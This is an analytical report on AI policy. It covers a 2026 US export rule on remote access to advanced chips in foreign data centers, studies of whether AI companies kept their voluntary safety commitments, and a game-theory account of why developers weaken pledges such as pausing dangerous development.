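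Data centers that already provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from the listed countries must have a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, or face future export restrictions. Applying by that date isn't enough. The rule doesn't define "significant volume", though WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million threshold.

The only exclusion is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products, services or content, as a video app does when it chooses the next clip. The system must be designed and used exclusively for that purpose, so the app's owner couldn't also use the chips to train a model that writes scripts. A data center can't easily confirm this without seeing the customer's code. The supplier must also report the arrangement to BIS.

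BIS also required a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because it sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the US are exempt from this requirement if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports.

### Data centers inside the United States

The rule's wording excludes data centers in the United States, although some descriptions of it refer to data centers "anywhere in the world". As National Law Review points out, the license requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a country, and export regulations define the last as a change within a "foreign country". Chips that a manufacturer delivers to a US data center have not been exported. The note on customer checks refers to the "foreign data center", and the preamble refers to "data centers outside of the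 United ...". Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives the same interpretation.

Whether a cloud company must check a customer depends on where the chips are, not on who runs them. WilmerHale notes that the rule makes no exception for data centers that US companies operate abroad. An American cloud company would need to check a Chinese customer that rents 1,000 H100s in Japan, but not one that rents the same chips in Virginia. Sanctions and other laws may still forbid the company from serving a particular customer.

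The 2024 proposal would have covered much of what the export rule leaves out.

| | Proposal of January 2024 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must check | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Chip suppliers, and in practice data centers outside the US |
| Which customers | All foreign customers | Companies based in or ultimately owned from 22 listed countries or Macau |
| What triggers action | A new account; for a report, training a large model with possible uses in cyberattacks | Access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP |
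| What follows | Identity records, and a report on the training run | A license application |
| Status | Never took effect, as far as is known | In force since November 19, 2026 |

The government may worry less about chips in the US because it can investigate a data center there and cut off a customer directly. But it first has to know about the customer, and no general rule requires providers to find out who their customers are. If foreign data centers turn Chinese customers away, some of those customers might move their work to American data centers.

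### What 12 million TPP can do

TPP combines a chip's speed with the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832

and the threshold corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

Fewer chips are needed to reach the threshold if they are newer. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or four full racks of its GB300 system, would be enough. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, more than twice the threshold, although that limit applied to shipments rather than access.

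At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. To reach 10^26 FLOP, the criterion in the 2023 order, they would need

10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or about ten and a half years

Heim and colleagues estimated that a developer would use about 60,000 H100s to do this in 90 days. The export rule therefore applies to customers with about one-eightieth as many chips, most of whom are far from able to train a frontier model. They could still fine-tune a downloaded model or run one at large scale.

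The threshold also measures capacity rather than total use. Read literally, it covers a Chinese customer that rents 800 H100s for a weekend but not one that rents 700 for a year, although the second could do about 160 times as much computing.

These invented customers all rent H100s from a data center in Japan:

| Customer | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Above the threshold and not excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|
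| Chinese retailer training a customer-service chatbot | 1,000 | 15.8 million | Yes |
| Chinese laboratory training a model on dangerous biology | 700 | 11.1 million | No |
| Chinese video app ranking clips | 5,000 | 79.2 million | No, if the supplier reports it |
| Canadian company training a frontier model without any safety tests | 60,000 | 950 million | No, because the customer is Canadian |

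The 12 million threshold wouldn't stop the biology laboratory, though other export controls on weapons might. The rule doesn't require anyone to question the Canadian company, because the checks cover who owns a customer, not how dangerous its model is. BIS could ask about the model when it considers a license, but only for customers from the listed countries.

A Chinese developer also gets no automatic benefit from making safety commitments. MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments in 2025. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims MiniMax and several other Chinese companies developed their latest models on advanced Nvidia chips that the US doesn't allow them to buy. Whether or not he is right, a data center would have to count MiniMax's use the same way as that of a Chinese company that had made no commitments.

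This makes sense for a rule meant to slow a rival country's progress, and BIS doesn't claim any other purpose. The rule could still help a future safety scheme, since data centers will have to find out who owns their customers and measure how much computing power those customers use. A government that wanted to know about large training runs could add a question about the model to those checks.

### Can BIS regulate a service?

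BIS presents the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Export law already lets BIS restrict a sale because of how the buyer will use the goods. Requiring a license for chips that a supplier knows will serve Chinese companies fits that pattern quite well.

The rule's legal basis is weaker when a foreign data center that already has its chips takes on a new customer. The customer receives only computing power, and BIS had advised for years that providing this service involved no export. WilmerHale doubts that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its authority, supports every part of the rule. A court might uphold the requirement at the time of sale but reject the idea that a change of customer is a transfer.

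BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would settle the question by extending export controls to access through the cloud. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told Congress that existing controls on physical exports did not cover remote access. An opponent of the rule could quote his statement against BIS, although an agency may ask for a clearer law without believing it lacks power under the existing one.

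The House passed the bill, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), but it had not become law when WilmerHale wrote on November 18, 2026. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

A final version of the 2024 proposal would avoid this dispute by requiring cloud providers to identify their customers without treating chip rental as an export, because Executive Order 13984 relies on the president's emergency economic powers rather than export law.

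### Was it already illegal?

BIS also claims that some of these rentals have needed a license since 2023. The October 2023 rule restricted chips "for" companies with headquarters in China. BIS now reads this to include chips in a data center where such a company is the only remote user or accounts for more than half of the computing power. It wants companies that broke the 2023 rule to report themselves.

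This test and the new threshold can each catch data centers that the other misses. If a small operator rents all of its 600 H100s to one Chinese company, the total is only 9.5 million TPP, below the threshold of 12 million, but that company is the sole user. If a larger operator rents 4,000 of its 10,000 chips to the same company, the company's share is below 50%, but the total is far above 12 million TPP.

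Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable", and National Law Review mocks them as describing a ban that nobody could see. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed earlier that year that the restrictions on Chinese-owned companies apply worldwide. That guidance concerned chips destined for those companies. It leaves open whether a chip that someone else owns and rents out counts as destined for its user.

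BIS's reading is most persuasive for a data center built for a single Chinese tenant, an arrangement that differs little from a purchase. It is much less fair to an operator that has many customers and relied on the 2009 advice. BIS could have warned such operators simply by withdrawing that advice in 2023.

### Too strict or too weak?

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the rule to be onerous, since operators will need a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers, and existing contracts may not give them the right to that information. Another firm, Morrison Foerster, thinks the main issues for companies to raise with BIS are the threshold and how access is added up. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, but the rule applies in the meantime.

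Many lawmakers want stricter controls. According to ETV Bharat, bills in the Senate would have the Department of Commerce track chips to detect diversion, let Congress review licenses for chip sales to China, and press allies to match US restrictions. Unlike customer checks, tracking could show a supplier that its chips had left the data center even if the paperwork indicated otherwise, but it wouldn't reveal who was using them remotely.

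Enforcement will also depend on relations with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Department of Commerce had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. BIS, which Lutnick oversees, will decide the license applications and could approve most of them without amending the rule.

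### Other countries

The European Union's main laws on AI and cybersecurity don't require cloud providers to verify their cloud customers' identities. The AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission about models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but it doesn't require their cloud providers to do so. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, requires cloud and data-center companies to manage security risks and report serious incidents. Its identity check applies to people who register internet domain names. The UK's Network and Information Systems Regulations likewise cover a cloud provider's own security, not its customers' identities.

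Identity checks are more widespread in China. Its Cybersecurity Law requires companies to obtain users' real identities for services such as internet access and online publishing, and Alibaba Cloud makes customers in mainland China register under their real names. These checks don't depend on how much compute a customer uses, so they apply even to someone who rents one small server.

Malaysia hosts much of the rented capacity. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Those figures would help the government estimate how much computing power the country has, but it would still have to ask the operators who is renting it.

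## Have companies kept their commitments?

Companies have kept many of their promises to publish documents, and some have let government testers examine models before release. Companies have offered much less evidence of thorough red-teaming, protection against theft, or rewards for outsiders who find flaws. They have plainly broken a few promises. More often, a company has read its promise narrowly, withdrawn it, or worded it so loosely that nobody can tell whether the company kept it.

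### Sixteen companies, thirty questions

The most detailed study is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), in which Wang, Huang and colleagues looked for public evidence that each of the sixteen signatories had done what it promised. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from a phrase in the text, and scored every company on all 30. They used only material that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports, so a company's score depended on what it had chosen to disclose.

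Two of the researchers scored every indicator independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Two people who each awarded half the points at random would agree about 50% of the time, so the scorers shared an understanding of most indicators. The researchers blame the disagreements largely on the vague wording of the commitments.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and they averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, with 13%.

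Part of that gap exists because the White House asked for nearly the same things from companies with very different businesses, including some that mostly don't develop models and so have few weights to protect.

| Commitment | Average score | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Companies that make no such models got full marks automatically |
| Publish reports on models | 64% | All 16 described capabilities; 5 published results of adversarial tests |
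| Research societal risks | 55% | 2 showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Share information on risks | 53% | 2 shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-team models | 35% | 2 covered every risk on the White House's list |
| Address society's greatest challenges | 35% | None showed that it helps citizens understand the technology |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 scored zero |
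| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | 10 or 11 scored zero |

The last row has two values because the paper scores Palantir at zero on this commitment in one place and at 100% in another.

The 92% average for labeling is inflated because companies that don't make sound or image models received the points automatically. Among the eight companies that make them, the average was 84%. Anthropic received four of its 24 points automatically, and without that category it would have 20 of 26 points, or 77%.

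Companies did best on promises that overlapped with what they already wanted to do. Every company described what its model could do, which also helps attract customers. The low score for weight security is weaker evidence of a broken promise, because describing those defenses could help thieves. The red-teaming results are more worrying, because a company can usually summarize its tests without helping an attacker, and testing was the first of the eight commitments.

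### How a document becomes a point

The White House signatories agreed to report the results of the adversarial tests they used to judge whether a model was fit for release. To score this commitment, Wang and colleagues chose each company's flagship model at the end of 2024 and searched its documentation for these results.

Amazon's technical report on its Nova models described internal and external red-teaming, by people and by automated tools, but didn't give the results, so Amazon scored 0. Anthropic scored 1 because it had published red-teaming results in an addendum to the Claude 3.5 documentation. The difference between 0 and 1 on this item is worth 3.3 percentage points of a company's overall score.

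The decision is fair because the pledge requires results. But the notes on Amazon also appear to contain a mistake. On this indicator, the scorers recorded that Amazon had reported external red-teaming, but on the separate indicator for external red-teaming, they gave it 0 and wrote that they had found no relevant evidence. One more point would have raised Amazon's score from 67% to 70%. Errors of this size hardly affect the averages, but they make small differences between companies unreliable.

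A yes-or-no score also doesn't measure quality, so a company that published one paragraph of results would get the same point as one that published fifty pages. And the researchers credited positive steps even when a company also did something that undermined those steps. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

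### Who published a framework after Seoul?

The Seoul signatories each promised to publish a safety framework before the February 2025 summit in France, a commitment that is much easier to check.

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework for severe risks, according to METR. METR lists six that had published nothing similar: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarized its existing AI governance without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

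Some of the missing companies had much less time to publish a framework than others. MiniMax and 01.AI joined only on February 7, three days before the summit opened, while Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed in May 2024 and had almost nine months. Neither Mistral nor Zhipu had published a framework by June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular report card on AI companies from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

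It's also hard to tell how many of the twelve frameworks exist because of the promise. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, and METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered only three policies. The later increase to twelve suggests that the deadline influenced the others.

The Seoul text also specified what a framework had to contain, including thresholds and a promise to stop if the risks stayed above them. METR checked the twelve policies for these and other elements.

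| Element | Policies that contain it | Policies that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models, accountability, a process for updates | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Testing that draws out a model's full ability | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

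Only six companies, 30% of the signatories, had thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. A more lenient count could include Amazon and xAI, which set conditions for halting deployment but not development, because the pledge refers to not developing "or" deploying a model.

Cohere's framework is the furthest from the summit's aims. It covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which are real problems for a company that sells AI to businesses. But it doesn't cover what Cohere would do if a model could help somebody build a weapon.

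METR recorded whether each element was present but did not assess how strong it was, and some of these elements have since changed. Six companies had all three. According to the Future of Life Institute, four of the six have weakened or voided their promises to pause. Anthropic did so two months after METR's comparison. The institute did not assess the other two companies, Microsoft and G42.

### The AI Safety Index

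The institute's Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, with a maximum score of 4.3. The table gives each company's overall score, its grades in three of the areas, and its record on the Seoul framework.

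| Company | Overall score | Safety framework | Information sharing | Existential safety | Seoul framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | B+ | D+ | Published |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | B- | D+ | Published |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B- | D | Published |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | D+ | F | Published |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | Signed, not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | F | Did not sign |
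| xAI | 0.65 | D | D | F | Published |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | Did not sign |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D- | F | Signed, not published |

The industry was weakest in *existential safety*, which covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers found that even the three leaders had no explicit strategy, so these companies earned their grades mainly for research and for supporting outside researchers.

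The reviewers also found gaps in the testing the White House commitments were supposed to encourage. No company had run a controlled trial with human participants to measure how much its current flagship model helps people cause harm. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its evaluations. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. That is compatible with a promise to test before public release, but it leaves the internal use largely unexamined.

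The index measures good practice rather than compliance, so a company can lose marks without breaking a commitment. It grades Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments. It also scores companies on whether they answered the institute's own survey and whether they endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), though none had promised to do either.

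Small differences in score mean little, because not every reviewer graded every area and each could decide how much weight to give an indicator. A different panel could easily have erased the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba, but not the larger gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the top three both here and in the study of the White House commitments, though in a different order. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both studies relied mainly on documents from the same companies.

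### Private compliance and private failure

All of these studies rely on what companies disclose, so a company gets a zero for excellent but undisclosed security and a point for an impressive published policy that it ignores. Only one of the eight White House commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a zero on any of the others doesn't establish that a company broke its promise.

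Wang and colleagues accept this, but reply that the companies made their promises in public, partly to earn public trust, and have often praised transparency, so it is reasonable to judge them on what they disclose. They also argue that most companies could disclose more without harming security or profit. Each indicator for weight security was met by at least one company, so the others could presumably disclose as much. For future commitments, they recommend that each signatory publish a report after six months on what it did to meet each promise and whether the promise changed its behavior.

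This is a good argument for demanding evidence, but missing evidence doesn't prove a breach. The argument also deals mainly with compliance that companies don't make public. Failures are harder to detect, because a company is unlikely to disclose them. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. When its experts were grading OpenAI in June 2026, OpenAI staff were already missing the warnings that preceded the attack on Hugging Face, and no outside scorer could have known this.

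The objection is weaker for the Seoul signatories, who promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out their commitments, as the law firm Freshfields notes. A signatory that discloses nothing falls short of at least that promise.

In 2024, the *MIT Technology Review* journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven White House signatories about their commitments, and six replied. She found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of information sharing and public reporting. Her results largely agree with the later scores, though companies' answers to a journalist are no easier to verify than the claims on their websites.

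Studies of this kind will get harder if companies disclose less. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The researchers had added criteria and companies, so the fall exaggerates any real change. A company can also score well without keeping every commitment. IBM scored 95 but hasn't published the framework it promised in Seoul.

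### Broken, reinterpreted, withdrawn or too vague?

Disappointing cases differ in ways that affect how to fix them, though critics often call them all broken promises. A company has *broken* a promise if the promise set a clear duty and the company didn't carry it out. It has *reinterpreted* a promise if its claim that it complied depends on a narrow reading of a key word. It has *withdrawn* a promise if it has openly replaced that promise with something weaker. A promise is *too vague to judge* if the company and a reasonable critic could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the company kept it.

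| Promise | What happened | The company's defense | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2023: "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope" | It opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later | The first version was experimental | Reinterpreted |
| OpenAI, 2023: the same | It released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card | GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model | Reinterpreted |
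| xAI, 2024: publish a safety framework before the summit in France | It published a draft in February 2025 and the finished framework in August | None known | Broken, then fulfilled late |
| Mistral and Z.ai, 2024: the same | Neither had published one by June 2026 | None known | Broken |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta: pause if a model becomes too dangerous | All four weakened or voided the promise | Some made it depend on what competitors do | Withdrawn |
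| xAI, 2025: publish Grok's system prompts and update them regularly | The most recent update as of June 2026 dated from December 2025 | None known | Too vague to judge |
| Meta, 2026: publish a specification of each frontier model's intended behavior | It had none for its Muse Spark model by June 2026 | None known | Too vague to judge |

Google defended releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card by saying it would publish one once the model left its experimental stage. The White House text sets no deadline for a report, so Google could claim that a card three weeks after release was enough. But the public was already using the model, and people can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one. If a company doesn't have to report on a model while calling it experimental, it can postpone the report for as long as it likes.

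OpenAI's defense of GPT-4.1 is stronger. The promise covers models more powerful than "the current industry frontier," and OpenAI itself had models more capable than GPT-4.1 by April 2025. However, the text gives GPT-4 as an example of that frontier, and GPT-4.1 was clearly better than GPT-4. OpenAI owed the public a report if "current" refers to July 2023, when it signed, but not if it refers to the day of each release.

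The White House used different wording for the companies that signed in September 2023, whose commitments cover any model more powerful than the company's own most advanced existing model. This avoids arguments about which models are at the industry frontier, though it would still exempt a less powerful model released alongside a better one.

xAI clearly missed the original deadline, which was the date of the summit. In its February draft, the company promised a revised version within three months, and it missed that deadline too. It published the finished framework about six months after the summit. The delay did less damage than Mistral's and Z.ai's continuing failure to publish a framework, since outsiders can now compare xAI's conduct with a written policy. However, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the framework's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure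 connects them to decisions about release.

The withdrawn promises to pause are more serious than any late document because they concern what a company will do with a dangerous model rather than what it will publish. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats the institute's findings as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement. Still, announcing a change is more honest than quietly ignoring a policy. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they explain why. That permission doesn't cancel the signatories' separate commitment to hold back a model whose risks they can't keep below their thresholds, so a company might weaken its own policy and still be nominally bound by the older promise.

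Frequent changes also make compliance harder to check. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. To check whether Anthropic followed its policy in April 2026, a reader first has to work out which version applied at the time. This is possible because METR keeps the old versions available.

xAI's promise about *system prompts*, the standing instructions a company gives its model before a conversation begins, followed two embarrassing incidents. Unauthorized changes to Grok's prompts led to political censorship in February 2025 and to racially charged statements that May. xAI responded by publishing the prompts and promising regular updates. At least five months without one sounds like a lapse, but if xAI hadn't changed the prompts, it had nothing to update. A promise to publish every change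 within a week would have settled the question.

Meta's specification is supposed to describe how a model should behave, including its honesty and whether it accepts being shut down. Meta also promised to publish tests of how well the model follows the specification, which would let outsiders compare the model's behavior with Meta's stated intentions. Meta set no deadline, so as of June 2026 the work was unfinished but not overdue.

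It is hard to show that a company has broken the vaguest commitments. The companies that signed the White House commitments agreed to "work toward information sharing" with each other and with governments. OpenAI received full marks for this commitment, based on evidence up to the end of 2024. In 2026, it told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any external body about serious incidents. Both facts are consistent with a commitment only to "work toward" sharing.

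### Promises that companies kept

The twelve published frameworks are the clearest success. Before 2023, no developer had published its thresholds, so few outsiders could have compared them. In the institute's survey, Anthropic and Meta also reported putting most of their frameworks' specific measures into practice, but nobody outside the companies has confirmed this.

As it promised, Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024 and keeps a log of changes, so anyone can check whether it is still publishing them. The published prompts don't show everything the model is told. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, has pointed out that they leave out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use.

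Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information with one another about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026, the Forum announced that they had done so. It didn't reveal which companies had shared information or what kind. Withholding details of a vulnerability may be sensible, but a count of reports from each member would help the public judge the claim without helping an attacker.

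Access for government testers is easier to confirm, because the testers can report on it themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models before and after release. In the study of the White House commitments, only these two companies got the point for sharing information with the government. The UK AI Security Institute has since published its own findings on several of their models, including some unfavorable ones.

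By 2026, this access had become less voluntary. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess the model, then opened it to the public on July 9. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. OpenAI cooperated, but it did so knowing that the government had just ordered a competitor to suspend a released model.

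According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September 2026 to match Anthropic's commitment to *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside the company. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since announced that it is allowing at least some form of this. Embedded evaluators could look for failures that public documents don't reveal, provided OpenAI lets them see its internal records and publish what they find.

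## Why would a company keep a commitment that costs it money?

Companies have kept their promises to publish documents more reliably than their promises to hold back a dangerous model. Publishing a document costs little, but a full assessment can delay a release by weeks while a rival signs up customers. A company that cares only about profit will therefore complete an assessment only if rushing would cost it more.

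### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies have each promised to complete a full assessment before releasing a new model. If both keep the promise, each earns 3, in arbitrary units. If both rush, each earns 2, because neither gets ahead and both sell a riskier product. If only one rushes, it earns 4 by reaching customers first, and the careful company earns 1.

| | Rival completes its assessment | Rival rushes |
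|---|---|---|
| Company completes its assessment | 3 each | 1 for the company, 4 for the rival |
| Company rushes | 4 for the company, 1 for the rival | 2 each |

A company that rushes earns 4 instead of 3 if its rival is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival also rushes. Rushing earns 1 more either way, so both companies rush and earn 2 each, even though they would each earn 3 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Promising to be careful doesn't help by itself, because it doesn't change any of the four payoffs.

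A penalty can change the company's incentives. The company compares its gain of 1 with the *expected penalty*, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection.

| Penalty | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Does rushing still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 0.8 | Yes |
| 2 | 60% | 1.2 | No |
| 3 | 40% | 1.2 | No |
| 10 | 5% | 0.5 | Yes |

If a company gains 1 by breaking a commitment, a penalty of 2 does not deter it when outsiders notice only 40% of the time, because the expected penalty is just 0.8. Voluntary commitments carry no fine, so any penalty has to come from elsewhere, such as lost customers or a damaged reputation. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company cut an assessment short.

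### What the game leaves out

The game is too pessimistic in several ways. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) used a general version of it in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, while all three worked at OpenAI. They warned that a game played only once makes cooperation look harder than it is, because real companies deal with each other repeatedly.

Suppose the two companies play every year, and each stays careful until the other rushes, then rushes forever. A company that rushes gains 1 this year and loses 1 in every later year, when it earns 2 instead of 3. If it values each year half as much as the one before, the later losses are worth ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, or 1 in total, which cancels the gain. A more patient company will stay careful. But this works only if each can see what the other did, and Askell and colleagues note that unclear agreements make it hard to tell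 whether a company has kept them. They also think that very fast progress could make AI development more like a game played once, which would weaken the incentive to cooperate even if no company had a huge lead.

Customers and liability can help too. Imagine that a company that rushes alone loses 1.5 in lawsuits and canceled contracts, so that it earns 2.5 instead of 4. If both rush, customers have no safer product to switch to, and each still earns 2. Now the best reply to a careful rival is to be careful, and the best reply to a rival that rushes is to rush. If *p* is the chance that the rival is careful, being careful pays when

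3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* > 2/3

Unlike in the original game, trust helps here, because a company will keep its word if it is fairly confident that its rival will too. Anything that makes a company's conduct easier to see therefore also makes its rival more likely to be careful. Both effects are weaker in AI than in most industries. Askell and colleagues point out that buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is and that the harm often falls on people who never bought it.

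An accident could also hurt the whole industry, for instance by provoking harsh regulation. This gives each company a reason to be careful, but a weaker one than it seems, because neither counts the damage it does to the other. Suppose each company that rushes adds a 10% chance of an accident that costs each company 6. Rushing then costs a company 0.6 in expected losses, which is still less than the 1 it gains, so both companies rush and earn 0.8 each. The accident would have to cost each company more than 10 to change either one's choice.

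How much a company gains by being first is also uncertain. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledge that later entrants can copy the leader's research and often do better. They assume that companies care only about profit in order to examine a bad case. But people who work on AI care about its effects, and some have resigned from leading developers over safety.

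### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the central promise of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. Anthropic hoped that other developers would adopt similar policies, in what it called a "race to the top". In terms of the simple game, it accepted the risk of earning 1 in order to persuade its rivals to be careful too.

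Anthropic's policy had some of the effect the company hoped for. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, according to Anthropic's own review (Anthropic, 2026). The company also credits the policy with making it develop better filters against chemical and biological misuse, at what it considers a reasonable cost.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. It had three reasons:

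- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they were dangerous, and by the time a long laboratory trial was over, more powerful models were available.
- The US government had come to favor competitiveness and growth over safety rules.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

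According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" as well as weak regulation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, explains the company's view that falling behind would itself be bad for safety. It also stresses that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

The third reason doesn't quite support the conclusion. If the required security was impossible, the old policy obliged Anthropic only to stop until it could achieve it, though that might have meant stopping for years while others continued. The disagreement is therefore over whether the world is safer if a careful company stays at the frontier or stops. Anthropic may be right that staying is safer, but every developer can say the same about itself, including one that is much less careful.

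Critics also worry about the precedent. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders regard the change as a broken commitment, and asks why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic can't. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense of the change, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. It concedes that readers could easily have got a different impression.

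The warning makes it harder to accuse Anthropic of deceit, but it also means the original pledge was weaker than it looked. A promise reassures a rival only if the company will keep it when that becomes expensive. Anthropic kept this one while the cost was moderate. By its own account, it restructured the policy before reaching the levels where the cost would have been very high.

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, is probably right that a pledge by one company won't last long if every competitor profits from its restraint. But he overstates the case when he argues that competition left Anthropic "no choice", since the company could have kept its promise and lost ground to competitors.

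### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can limit its losses by making its promise conditional. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's current policy is to delay a model only if the company has a clear lead or its competitors are equally careful.

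A conditional promise, such as "I will be careful if you are," makes sense in the version of the game where trust matters, because it protects a company from earning 1 and still lets both earn 3. But each company decides for itself whether the condition holds. If OpenAI wrongly concluded that a rival's safeguards were poor, it could loosen its own, and the rival could respond by doing the same. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's would slow this, but a single developer with no safety policy could still lower the standard for everyone else.

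In 2018, OpenAI pledged to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, before OpenAI did. Askell and colleagues cite this pledge as a way to avoid a harmful race. If a rival pulled ahead, OpenAI would help it instead of weakening its own safeguards. But OpenAI would first have had to judge that the rival was close and had sound values, and a company near the front of the race has strong reasons to decide otherwise.

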